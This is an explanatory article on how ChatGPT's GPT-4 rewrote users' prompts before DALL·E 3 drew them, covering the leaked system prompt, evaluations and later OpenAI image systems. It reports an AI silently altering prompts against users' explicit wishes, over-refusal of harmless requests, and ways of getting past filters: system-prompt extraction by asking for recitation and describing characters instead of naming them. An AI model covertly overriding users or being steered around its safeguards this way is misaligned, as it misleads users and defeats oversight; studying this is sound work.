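# Prompt transformation in DALL·E 3: how a language model rewrote users' prompts as a safety measure

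## How ChatGPT rewrote prompts before DALL·E 3 drew them

DALL·E 3 was a text-to-image model from OpenAI. It was trained on pictures paired with captions and produced new pictures from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI released it in October 2023 inside ChatGPT, its chat service, for Plus and Enterprise customers. Users there wrote to GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, and GPT-4 wrote the prompts that DALL·E 3 received. OpenAI called this rewriting "prompt transformation" and used it partly to get better pictures and partly as a safety measure.

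Before DALL·E 3, in which a language model rewrote the whole request, OpenAI had added words to some DALL·E 2 prompts. Its July 2022 post *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts that described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. OpenAI did not explain how it worked, but *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) recounts how the Twitter user Andy Baio exposed it the same day. He typed "a sign that spells" with nothing after it and got people with signs that read "woman", "black" or "Asian". A spokesperson later confirmed in New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) that OpenAI was adding a race and gender to such prompts, "with weights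 based on the world's population".

### One request from start to finish

In *Now add a walrus*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) documented a conversation with ChatGPT in which he typed "A super posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco F1". GPT-4 expanded those eleven words into four prompts of 38 to 40 words each, and DALL·E 3 drew one picture from each prompt.

| Medium | The pelican | The surroundings |
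|---|---|---|
| Photo | "a refined pelican wearing a shiny gold monocle", perched on a railing | Cars blurring past, yachts at anchor in the harbor |
| Illustration | "a sophisticated pelican donning a crystal clear monocle" | A track full of speeding cars, the Mediterranean with yachts |
| Watercolor painting | "a posh pelican, its feathers groomed to perfection", with a delicate monocle | Cars at breakneck speed, a shimmering sea |
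| Vector image | "an elegant pelican with a classy monocle" | Cars forming a streak of color, yachts on the water |

Each prompt kept everything Willison asked for: the pelican, the monocle and the race. GPT-4 added the railing and the yachts and chose the medium.

ChatGPT then sent the prompts to the image model in a tool call, a structured message from one program to another. Willison used his browser's developer tools to capture one such call from later in the same conversation, after he had added a walrus and turned both animals into Muppets. He had just asked for bow ties on both of them in one of the pictures. The message went from "assistant", the label for ChatGPT, to "dalle.text2im", the image tool. It contained a rewritten prompt, a picture size of 1024 by 1024 pixels and a seed, a number that sets the random starting point for an image. The prompt was the earlier one with a bow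 tie added for each animal, and it did not include Willison's own sentence about bow ties.

This arrangement also let people revise a picture in ordinary conversation. After getting the first four pelican pictures, Willison wrote "More like the first one please". That sentence alone would be meaningless to an image model, but GPT-4 used the earlier conversation to write four new prompts, all for photographs of a pelican with a monocle at the Monaco Grand Prix.

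### Refusing and rewriting

Rewriting was one of several protections around the model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company's account of the risks it had tested for and what it had done about them, bears the date 3 October. OpenAI had already filtered the most explicit sexual and violent pictures out of the training data. It then lists five further measures, under the heading "Mitigation Stack":

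- ChatGPT refusals: the chat model declines to write an image prompt for some sensitive subjects.
- Prompt input classifiers: models that sort text into categories, such as OpenAI's existing Moderation API, look for messages that may break the usage policy. A message that does leads to a refusal.
- Blocklists: these are lists of forbidden text, which OpenAI drew up from its work on DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the results of early users.
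- Prompt transformations: ChatGPT rewrites the request before DALL·E 3 receives it.
- Image output classifiers: models inspect the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it.

OpenAI combined several safety measures because checks on the words alone are easy to get around. A person who wants a bloody picture can ask for "red liquid", which a filter for the word "blood" would miss.

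GPT-4 both refused requests and rewrote prompts, but these are separate measures. A user whose request is refused gets no picture and knows that it failed, while a user whose prompt is rewritten gets a picture, perhaps of something slightly different from the request, and may not notice the change. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, a news report on the system card, described the rewriting as "stealth moderation" for violations that looked unintentional, and contrasted it with the blatant cases that ChatGPT blocked. If OpenAI sends requests through all five measures and few forbidden pictures come out, that is evidence that the measures work in combination, but it doesn't show how much rewriting contributed.

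GPT-4 changed users' prompts in three ways. It added detail, because DALL·E 3 made better pictures from long descriptions than from short ones. It replaced branded objects and the names of public figures with generic descriptions. It also specified the gender and ethnicity of people the user had not described. These changes were combined in a single passage of text, so a reader of the finished prompt could not always tell which words were meant to improve the picture and which were added as policy. GPT-4 did not replace every brand name. When Willison asked for Muppets, the word "Muppet" stayed in all four prompts.

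### The instructions behind the rewriting

OpenAI guided the rewriting through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message. The company also tried having another language model rewrite GPT-4's prompts once more, but left that step out of the released product. In the system card, OpenAI says the deployed system balances performance against complexity and delay "by just tuning the system prompt". The rewriting rules were therefore English sentences, which the company could edit without retraining either model.

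OpenAI left those sentences out of the system card, but users soon obtained them because ChatGPT would recite its instructions when asked. On 7 October, four days after the system card's date, Willison (2023) quoted the leaked rule on artists' styles on his weblog. His later article links to a copy that Dustin Miller had extracted and shared. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed the text at length.

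ChatGPT was instructed to translate any description that was not in English, to write four captions unless the user wanted another number, and never to make more than four images. Each caption had to start with the type of image, be "extremely descriptive and detailed", and be more than three sentences long. At least one or two of the four images had to be photos unless the request suggested otherwise. The longest rules covered how to describe people and how to disguise the identity of anyone the user had named.

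Willison's pelican prompts match most of these instructions. There are four of them, each opens with a medium, and one asks for a photo. But each has only two sentences, which doesn't fit the rule on length. The wording of the instructions may have changed between copies, or GPT-4 may not have followed them. An instruction in a system prompt makes a behavior more likely but does not guarantee it, which limits its use as a control.

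Willison thought it very unlikely that ChatGPT had invented the extracted text, a suspicion people raise whenever a system prompt leaks. Language models do invent things, but they are very good at repeating text from earlier in their context, the text available to them when they reply. He had yet to see a documented case of a leaked prompt that turned out to be wrong, and he also extracted the DALL·E instructions again himself. The Decoder adds that ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts, which would be unlikely if it were making the text up.

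The tool call that Willison captured provides a further check on the extracted text because it does not depend on ChatGPT's recitation. The text ends with a technical definition of a tool named "text2im", in a group named "dalle", with fields for prompts, size and seeds. The message in Willison's browser went to a tool with the same name and had exactly those fields. OpenAI had not officially confirmed the text when The Decoder published it, but there is strong evidence that it is a close copy of the instructions in use in October 2023. It does not show any changes OpenAI made later.

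### Where people could read the rewritten prompt

In ChatGPT, a user could read the prompt behind a picture by clicking on the picture, and on a phone the user also had to turn the screen sideways. The conversation itself normally did not show the prompt. Willison found that ChatGPT received a note with the finished images that included the order "DO NOT UNDER ANY CIRCUMSTANCES list the DALL·E prompts". The extracted instructions are inconsistent on this point, with a request at the start to summarize the prompts for the user in plain text and a ban a few lines later on referring to them at all.

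GPT-4 also rewrote the prompts that developers sent from their own software through a programming interface (API). OpenAI's guide *What's new with DALL·E 3?* (6 November 2023) explains that this happened to every prompt before DALL·E 3 received it, and that developers could not turn it off. In one example, the developer asks for "An infinite, uniform grid of tessellated cubes". The 54-word rewrite describes the cubes both as "painted carefully" and as part of "a digitally rendered image".

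The API returned the rewritten prompt with the picture, in a field named revised_prompt. According to the developer documentation, as a user quotes it in the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, the language model rewrote prompts "for safety reasons, and to add more detail". The documentation also suggested that users who wanted to keep their own wording begin the prompt by explaining that they needed to test very simple prompts, and ask for no added detail. This was only a request to the language model, so it wasn't guaranteed to work, but the user who posted it reported that it had worked pretty well.

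Microsoft sold access to DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service and documented the rewriting there in more detail. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which also uses the term prompt revision, the service first revises the prompt. A content filter then evaluates the prompt and, where applicable, the picture. If the filter blocks the request, the developer receives the category and severity of the problem. Microsoft says the revision is meant to improve the pictures and reduce requests for disallowed content, such as public figures and trademarked characters.

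In one example, the request was for a watercolor of the Seattle skyline, and the prompt returned in the revised_prompt field added a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. The same request could produce a different rewrite because the language model's output varies from run to run. Customers could not disable or customize the revision.

OpenAI notes in the system card that ChatGPT and the API had different protections in some cases, and that its testers could get different results from them. A finding about the API's revised_prompt may therefore not hold for ChatGPT.

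### The end of DALL·E 3

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator with one that was part of the language model GPT-4o (*Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025). DALL·E 3 remained available through a separate "DALL·E GPT", a version of ChatGPT set up only for that purpose.

Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on 4 March 2026, and existing installations stopped working. OpenAI ended its own service in two steps, which several news reports confused, as Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) pointed out. Developers lost access on 12 May 2026, the shutdown date in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, after six months' notice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* scheduled the DALL·E GPT to retire on 30 August 2026. OpenAI's *Image generation in ChatGPT* now directs anyone who asks for DALL·E to the newer ChatGPT Images.

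## Adding detail to short prompts

GPT-4 lengthened prompts because OpenAI had trained DALL·E 3 mostly on long descriptions. An image model learns what words mean from pictures and their captions, but people who write captions on the web tend to name the main subject and leave out the background, the colors and the number of objects. Some captions barely describe the picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's research paper on DALL·E 3, includes a photo of a bathtub whose web caption reads "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk".

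The team therefore built a captioner, a model that writes descriptions of pictures, and trained it to describe the surroundings, style, colors and any visible text as well as the main subject. Its caption for the bathtub picture was several sentences long and mentioned a wooden accent wall, three pendant lights and a potted plant. OpenAI ran the captioner on all its training pictures, then trained DALL·E 3 on a mix of 95% machine-written captions and 5% original human ones.

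Betker and colleagues included human captions to stop the model from learning accidental patterns in the captioner's writing, which image models do easily. If every training caption starts with a space, for example, the model will work badly on prompts that don't. But in tests on smaller models, a higher share of machine-written captions always gave better results, so the team kept only a few human ones. As a result, DALL·E 3 worked best on text that resembled the captioner's long descriptions, and few people type prompts like that.

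### How GPT-4 expanded a prompt

OpenAI closed this gap by having GPT-4 expand the user's few words into the kind of description DALL·E 3 was trained on. Betker and colleagues call this "upsampling", a term from signal processing, where it means raising the resolution of a recording or picture.

Their appendix includes the instruction they used. GPT-4 had to imagine itself on a team of bots, with a partner that would draw whatever it described. It had to write one description per request, between 15 and 80 words long, and make short prompts "extremely detailed and descriptive". If the user wanted a change to an earlier picture, GPT-4 had to rework the whole description instead of just making it longer. ChatGPT had a different set of instructions, but its prompts for Willison's pelicans are also well within the 15-to-80-word range.

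One of the paper's examples is the nine-word prompt "Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter." The prompt implies that the coin and the pizza have swapped sizes, and that there is a buyer and a seller. GPT-4's 48-word version describes a person at a pizza counter holding "a gigantic quarter the size of a pizza" while the cashier hands over a tiny pizza in return. Because this version describes each object plainly, the image model no longer has to infer the sizes and roles.

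GPT-4 also made the cashier "wide-eyed with astonishment" and filled the background with toppings and amazed customers, none of which the prompt mentioned. The instruction encouraged such additions and included sample exchanges for GPT-4 to imitate. In one, the user asks for a frog playing dominoes, and the sample answer gives the frog a jacket, jeans and an elderly raccoon as an opponent, and sets the game in a forest. Such details may delight a user with no particular picture in mind, but they take some control away from someone who wanted only a frog and some dominoes.

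### The Drawbench test

Betker and colleagues used Drawbench, a collection of prompts that expose common failures to follow instructions, to measure the effect of longer prompts. They ran the test once with the short original prompts and once with GPT-4's expanded versions. Each time, they generated four pictures per prompt with each of DALL·E 3, DALL·E 2, and Stability AI's competing model, Stable Diffusion XL. GPT-V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, judged whether each picture correctly followed the original prompt in both runs, so details that GPT-4 had added could not raise the score.

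| Model | Correct with short prompts | Correct with upsampled prompts | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| DALL·E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% | 3.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

Upsampling cut DALL·E 3's failure rate by about a third, from 29.6% of pictures to 19.0%. The other two models gained much less from the same expanded prompts, which would be consistent with DALL·E 3 having learned to use long prompts by training on long captions. But most of its lead came from the model itself, since DALL·E 3 with short prompts still beat both competitors with expanded prompts by at least 18 points.

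The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the captions, because DALL·E 3 had many other improvements, as Betker and colleagues point out. Their earlier experiment gave better evidence, because it used smaller models that differed only in their training captions. Models trained on machine-written captions did slightly better than a model trained on human captions when the test used human captions, and markedly better when it used long, descriptive ones. So training on machine-written captions and prompting with detailed descriptions each seem to have made the other more useful.

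GPT-V did no better than chance on prompts that asked for a certain number of objects, so the team also had people compare the three models' Drawbench pictures. They too put DALL·E 3 first. But they did not compare short prompts with longer ones, so only GPT-V's judgment supports the 10.6-point gain from longer prompts. The researchers had also told GPT-V to ignore any objects the prompt did not mention, so adding such objects would not have lowered DALL·E 3's score.

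Longer prompts could not make up for everything the image model had failed to learn. The captioner was unreliable about where objects stood in a picture, and so was DALL·E 3, which often misplaced objects when a prompt used phrases such as "to the left of". One failure shown in the paper is a cartoon that was supposed to show a horse riding an astronaut. The prompt was already long and detailed, and it stated plainly which was the rider.

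### When users wanted a particular picture

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2025), Jahani, Manning and colleagues tested rewriting on a task where added details could make the results worse. In December 2023 they recruited people online and showed each person one of 15 target pictures, such as a stock photo or a piece of graphic design. Participants had 25 minutes and at least ten prompts to reproduce the target as closely as possible. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was among the top fifth. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses, and analyzed the first ten prompts from each of 1,893 participants.

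The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three conditions:

- DALL·E 2, which had no rewriting by a language model.
- DALL·E 3 with GPT-4's normal rewriting ("revised").
- DALL·E 3 with a hidden line in front of every prompt, asking GPT-4 to use the prompt exactly as written ("verbatim").

Participants did not know which model they were using, or that GPT-4 might change their words. To score a prompt, the researchers generated ten pictures from it and compared each with the target using CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a long list of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as directions in space, so a higher score means a closer match. A second measure, designed to agree better with human judgments of similarity, gave consistent results.

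On average, participants with verbatim DALL·E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than those with DALL·E 2. With GPT-4's rewriting, the advantage was only 0.0069. The share of the gain that disappeared is therefore:

(0.0164 − 0.0069) ÷ 0.0164 ≈ 0.58, or 58%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 76%, so the loss was substantial even at the low end. But the full gain of 0.0164 was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed what the participant meant.

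In the experiment, participants using verbatim DALL·E 3, where GPT-4 mostly left their prompts alone, wrote prompts 24% longer than those using DALL·E 2, and the difference grew as they went on. When the researchers ran the DALL·E 2 group's prompts through DALL·E 3, they got only about half of the DALL·E 3 group's improvement over the DALL·E 2 group. The other half came from the prompts people wrote while using DALL·E 3 and seeing what it could do. Those prompts brought no detectable benefit on DALL·E 2. The researchers did not establish which changes in wording helped, so greater length may not fully explain the benefit.

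The 58% comes from a copying task, which penalizes invention because anything GPT-4 adds is likely to be missing from the target. Most people who ask for a picture have no target to match. The verbatim condition also involved some rewriting, since GPT-4 still changed 59% of the prompts despite the hidden line. On a scale where 100 means identical text, the prompts that reached DALL·E 3 in that condition averaged 77 for similarity to the participants' own wording, against 44 with normal rewriting. The experiment therefore compared light rewriting with heavy rewriting. If rewriting caused the harm, a group with no rewriting would probably have done even better, which would make 58% an underestimate.

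The Drawbench result and this one are compatible. Many Drawbench prompts are short or deliberately awkward, and any picture that contains what the prompt asked for can pass, so GPT-4 had a lot to clarify and could add details without making the picture fail. Jahani's participants were working from a picture that GPT-4 could not see. One of them had already specified blond hair, a surgical mask, black gloves and a red shopping basket, which left little for GPT-4 to add except guesses. Someone who knows what the picture should look like is the best person to supply the detail, and GPT-4 is more useful when nobody has decided yet. Both studies found that DALL·E 3 could make use of better prompts in a way that DALL·E 2 could not.

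Neither study tested whether ordinary users liked their pictures better with prompt rewriting. Betker and colleagues did ask people which pictures they preferred and which followed the prompt more closely, but again to compare models. For the second question, the raters saw GPT-4's expanded prompt, so a picture could win by matching details that were not in the original prompt.

### Prompt enhancers in later systems

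If rewriting helps some requests and harms others, the obvious remedy is to let developers turn it off. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft offered that option for DALL·E 3, but Google did for Imagen 3 and Imagen 4. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a language model that adds detail to prompts for both models. It is on by default, and Google warns that disabling it may produce worse pictures that match the prompt less well. Google returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. Developers who write longer, more careful prompts therefore cannot see how they were changed, although Jahani's results give the most reason to check those prompts.

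Newer image models do some of this work themselves by planning a picture before drawing it. On 21 April 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 with a "thinking" mode that could reason about a request and search the web. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the mode can turn "a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image". This is a more ambitious version of prompt upsampling because a model with web search can look up facts, such as the date of a local festival for a poster, whereas GPT-4 could add plausible details.

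At launch, users could choose between the thinking mode and a faster "instant" mode, but the extended thinking features were only for paying customers, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. The Decoder tried both modes on a prompt that included a horse riding an astronaut, which DALL·E 3 had failed to draw, and both handled it well. In Google's Gemini 3 image models, thinking is on by default and developers cannot turn it off, according to Google documentation quoted by APIYI, a vendor of access to AI models. The model draws interim pictures to test the composition before it produces the final one.

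OpenAI's current API still revises prompts, but only on one of its two main routes, the Responses API, which is built for conversations. There, a chat model receives the developer's request and calls the image model. OpenAI states that the chat model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance", and none of the listed settings turns this off. OpenAI gives the example of a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". The developer can still read the new wording in the revised_prompt field.

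The other route, the Image API, sends the prompt directly to the image model without passing it through a chat model, so it is probably better for developers who want to keep their own wording. OpenAI's technical reference for this route, *Images*, lists revised_prompt as a field that the current GPT Image models do not return. But the missing field does not prove that the image model works from the prompt alone, because the newest models also plan.

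OpenAI announced those models on 4 November 2026 in *Introducing Images 2.6*. Developers can adjust how much the models plan with a setting called "complexity". In OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, the same prompt for a paper-cut football team celebrating a championship produces different designs at low, medium and high complexity. The first two have a large banner in front of the team, while the third puts the banner in the stands, leaving the foreground to the players. OpenAI expects the setting to make little visible difference if a prompt already fixes the layout, text and style.

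OpenAI warns in its general guide to image generation that more planning can also "introduce unwanted changes", and suggests starting with low complexity for small edits. Developers can set complexity to low, medium or high, but they can't turn planning off. The default is high. According to the prompting guide, these models do not support reasoning summaries, so a developer who gets an unexpected picture has less information to explain it than a DALL·E 3 user, who could read the rewritten prompt.

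## Removing names and refusing harmful requests

GPT-4 could leave the rest of a scene mostly unchanged when it replaced a famous person's name with a general description. The DALL·E 3 system card includes three examples.

| Name in the request | GPT-4's replacement | The scene |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un | "A political leader" | On a beach in Hawaii in a floral shirt and shorts, playing the ukulele |
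| LeBron James | "A professional basketball player" | Riding as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby |
| Nelson Mandela | "a well-respected elderly black politician" | Wearing a Black Panther suit |

In the instructions that Willison quoted, OpenAI told GPT-4 to reveal only a named person's gender and physique. This applied even to people GPT-4 did not recognize and to misspelled names such as "Barake Obema". GPT-4 also had to replace "president" with "politician" and "Pope" with "religious figure", because a title can identify someone almost as well as a name. It could keep a name that would appear only as text in the image, such as on a banner. The Mandela example keeps his age, race and reputation, which these instructions forbid, so OpenAI may have produced it with an earlier set.

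OpenAI's instructions let GPT-4 name artists such as Van Gogh or Klimt, but it had to replace the name of anyone who had worked within the last 100 years, such as Picasso or Kahlo, with three adjectives for the style, a movement or era, and the artist's main medium. A prompt for a garden in the style of Kahlo might reach DALL·E 3 as a request for a vivid, symbolic, dreamlike oil painting, with a mention of Surrealism. The system card describes a narrower rule, under which ChatGPT refuses when a user asks for the style of a living artist. Picasso died in 1973, so this rule would not cover a request for his style, but the instructions would still require GPT-4 to replace his name.

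OpenAI revealed less about brands, and the system card gives no example of a branded object that GPT-4 made generic. The passages Willison quoted have rules for people, artists and studios but none for products, which might be why the word "Muppet" stayed in his prompts. OpenAI warns that DALL·E 3 may draw a branded object the user didn't ask for, because some everyday things are closely associated with one brand.

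### The cost of a refusal

OpenAI restricted pictures of public figures because of concerns about disinformation, consent and misrepresentation. Those concerns could justify either refusing a request or rewriting it. In its tests, OpenAI counted the system's response as correct if it refused or if it changed the prompt so that no public figure appeared.

The advantage of rewriting is that the user still gets a picture. Someone who asks for LeBron James as a jockey may mean no harm and might be happy with any basketball player on a racehorse.

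OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, reports how refusals by the chat model affected safety and permitted requests. One test used thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With only the checks on prompts and finished pictures, the system avoided forbidden output in 95.5% of cases and fulfilled 94.1% of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the first figure rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%. On prompts that reflected everyday use, the chat model's refusals made almost no difference to either measure.

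Image models can also refuse harmless requests while accepting harmful ones. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for needless refusals by image models, pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones. In the illegal activities category, the web version of DALL·E 3 refused more of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. In one pair, it refused a prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted one for a picture of people charting such routes in a warehouse.

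The benchmark paper then tested whether having Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite harmless prompts would reduce refusals. Refusal rates fell somewhat, but the new prompts often lost the original meaning, and Google's Imagen 3 still refused more than 40% of them. Rewriting can therefore also deny people what they asked for, in a way that is harder to notice than a refusal.

### Public figures nobody had named

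OpenAI used the Kim, James and Mandela prompts to illustrate a failure in DALL·E 3-early, the prototype it gave to a small group of users before the launch. The prototype sometimes drew public figures who were not named in the prompt, and a phrase such as "a famous pop-star" could be enough. The image model had learned what famous people look like, so it could still draw them after their names were removed. Testers also found that they could deliberately get a particular public figure by hinting at who it was.

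OpenAI analyzed more than 100,000 requests to the prototype and found public figures in about 3,500 pictures, or less than 2.6%. It responded by making ChatGPT refuse more requests, extending the blocklist, and adding a classifier to check finished pictures for public figures, and then ran two tests.

In one test, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts that asked for public figures. A classifier selected the resulting pictures that contained faces, the image-reading GPT-V identified the faces, and people reviewed the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the pictures from DALL·E 3-early and in none from DALL·E 3-launch, the version released in October 2023. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 prompts were refused, so the zero for DALL·E 3-launch may be based on far fewer than 500 pictures.

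The 2.5% is surprisingly low, given that OpenAI says the prototype could "reliably" draw public figures, in some cases when users simply asked for them. OpenAI tested the prototype with its existing safety measures on, and these, perhaps including rewriting, had probably stopped most of the pictures. But OpenAI gives no figure for the image model without safeguards.

The other test used 500 early-user prompts that OpenAI had already found likely to produce public figures. These prompts were less explicit than GPT-4's. About 0.7% led to a picture of a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and the image component, which included the output classifier, refused another 29.0%. About 36.5% produced pictures without public figures.

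Rewriting can account for at most some of that 36.5%, because the system refused most of the other prompts. Even in those cases, DALL·E 3 might have drawn an unknown face without GPT-4's rewriting. Both tests measured all the mitigations together, and OpenAI did not repeat either test with rewriting switched off.

### A test of rewriting alone

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, came closer to measuring the effect of the rewriting alone. They had GPT-4 follow the instructions extracted from ChatGPT to rewrite requests for 50 well-known fictional characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. They sent the rewritten prompts to Playground v2.5, an openly available image model. GPT-V judged whether each character was recognizable in the images, with an accuracy of 82.5%.

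The researchers also tried negative prompts, which list things for the image model to avoid. Each character's list contained the name and ten words closely associated with it.

| Prompt | Recognizable characters out of 50 | With a negative prompt added |
|---|---|---|
| Character's name | 30.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-4's rewritten version | 14.3 | 4.3 |

These are averages over three runs. Rewriting alone cut the number of recognizable characters by about half, and the combination removed most of the rest. The pictures also stayed close to the general idea of the request, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. Their score for matching that idea, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.75 to 0.80 with rewriting alone, probably because the new prompts were more detailed.

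That detail also helps explain the failures. When He and colleagues entered the single word "Mario", GPT-4 removed the name but still described him closely, as a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy mustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Prompts that failed to disguise a character contained more of the words that most often appear with the character's name in web captions. OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to write vivid prompts that kept their subjects anonymous, which is hard to do when the subject is famous.

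Describing a character can be nearly as effective as naming it. Playground v2.5 produced recognizable versions of about 60% of the characters from their names, and about 48% from 60-word descriptions without the names. The words "videogame, plumber" alone consistently produced Mario. DALL·E 3 blocked requests that named a character, but some descriptions got past its safeguards and produced the character.

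The experiment by He and colleagues is limited as evidence about public figures because it used a different image model and tested fictional characters, who tend to have distinctive costumes. A politician in a plain suit may be easier to disguise.

### The objection to silent changes

OpenAI told GPT-4 to "silently modify" prompts that referred to specific people, and to do so "EVEN WHEN the instructions ask for the prompt to not be changed". This instruction is the best evidence for The Decoder's description of the rewriting as stealth moderation. Offert and Phan (2024) made a similar complaint about DALL·E 2, describing the words OpenAI added to prompts as "putting words in the user's mouth". They also use the term "shadow prompting", which they credit to Eryk Salvaggio.

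If users aren't told that their prompt was changed, a teacher who asks for a picture of Mandela and gets an unnamed elderly politician may think it's a bad likeness and keep trying, or may not notice and use it in class. The instruction to change prompts even when users explicitly ask for no changes is the hardest part to defend, because those users have said exactly what they want.

OpenAI did disclose in the system card that ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, and users could click on a picture to read the prompt behind it. Willison was more impressed than troubled. He thought the rules clearly came from months of testing and were meant to counter the image model's "harmful or embarrassing capabilities."

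OpenAI's stated reasons explain why it didn't want to draw public figures, but not why GPT-4 should replace their names without telling the user. GPT-4 could have replaced the name and said so. In the same instructions, OpenAI told it to recommend other ideas when someone asked for a politician, and to say "I can't reference this artist" when someone named a recent painter, though without mentioning the policy. OpenAI may have worried that explaining each substitution would teach people how to get around it, but it doesn't argue this in the system card.

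### OpenAI's policy after DALL·E 3

In March 2025, OpenAI stopped trying to block all pictures of public figures. With the new image generator in GPT-4o, users could ask for adult public figures by name, and anyone who did not want to be depicted could opt out. OpenAI said the change allowed educational, historical, satirical and political uses. It still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, as well as violent, hateful or erotic pictures that broke its rules. It also continued to refuse requests for pictures in the style of living artists.

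OpenAI listed four safety measures for GPT-4o: refusals by the chat model, blocking of prompts, blocking of finished pictures, and extra protection for minors. It did not list prompt rewriting. OpenAI may still have rewritten prompts, but the new policy removed much of the need to disguise names.

Something like prompt rewriting reappeared in April 2026 with ChatGPT Images 2.0. Its system card again lists refusals and blocking as the safety layers, but OpenAI adds that it trained the thinking mode to "safely transform" harmful requests into harmless ones. OpenAI does not say whether this involves rewriting the prompt, as GPT-4 did for DALL·E 3.

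OpenAI tested both modes with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. It ran the prompts more than once in thinking mode to get enough failures to study. Before any filtering, 22.0% of the pictures from instant mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7% from thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to the safe transformations.

After filtering, the two modes were almost equally safe. OpenAI's checks caught 96.1% of the forbidden pictures from instant mode but only 87.5% of those from thinking mode, perhaps because these were harder to recognize. Forbidden pictures that no check caught made up about 0.9% of the total in instant mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. The main benefit of the transformations was therefore that fewer attempts ended in a blocked picture, about 6% in thinking mode compared with 21% in instant mode.

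In September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* again listed refusals and blocking but not rewriting. OpenAI tested two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with another set of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
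| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, so the newer models may be no safer than Images 2.0. Sunburst produced a safe picture for 90.4% of the political prompts but only 10.4% of the sexual ones, and the system blocked nearly all the rest. OpenAI does not explain why the pictures were safe. The model may have toned down the request, or the prompt may have failed to produce what its writer intended.

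### Research on rewriting unsafe prompts

Other developers have continued to use rewriting as a safety measure. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an open image model with a prompt rewriter that clarifies ambiguous requests and removes unsafe content, as a "first line of content moderation". In *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025), a language model receives different instructions for each type of risk, and its new prompt replaces the original only after passing a safety check. In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026), the language model replaces only the words a detector has flagged.

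All of these systems work on the text alone, so a prompt that looks harmless can still produce a harmful picture, as happened with DALL·E 3-early's "political leader". They may also rewrite a prompt that would have been fine. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve both problems by giving the rewriter the picture as well as the text.

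Their system first draws a picture from the user's original prompt. A model that reads text and images then compares the picture with the request, and keeps the picture or writes a new prompt for another attempt. To train this model, the researchers took 3,390 prompts from a collection known to produce inappropriate pictures, and generated a picture from each. They had GPT-4.1 decide which pictures to keep and write safer prompts for the others.

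They compared the result with an earlier text-only rewriter on 300 prompts about sex, harassment, self-harm, illegal activity, violence and shocking content. The table shows the share of pictures that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate.

| Image model | Text-only rewriter | Up to one revision | Up to three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38% | 35% | 31% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 37% | 34% | 30% |
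| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35% | 32% | 30% |

Seeing the picture helped with all three models, and further revisions helped a little more, though each revision requires generating another picture. Nearly a third of the pictures were still inappropriate. The researchers chose difficult prompts and old image models, so this rate is a poor guide to commercial systems, but it is far too high for rewriting to be the only safeguard.

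Jeon and colleagues then trained the rewriter further, with a reward for each picture that combined safety and faithfulness to the user:

reward = (1 − harm score) + β × match with the original prompt

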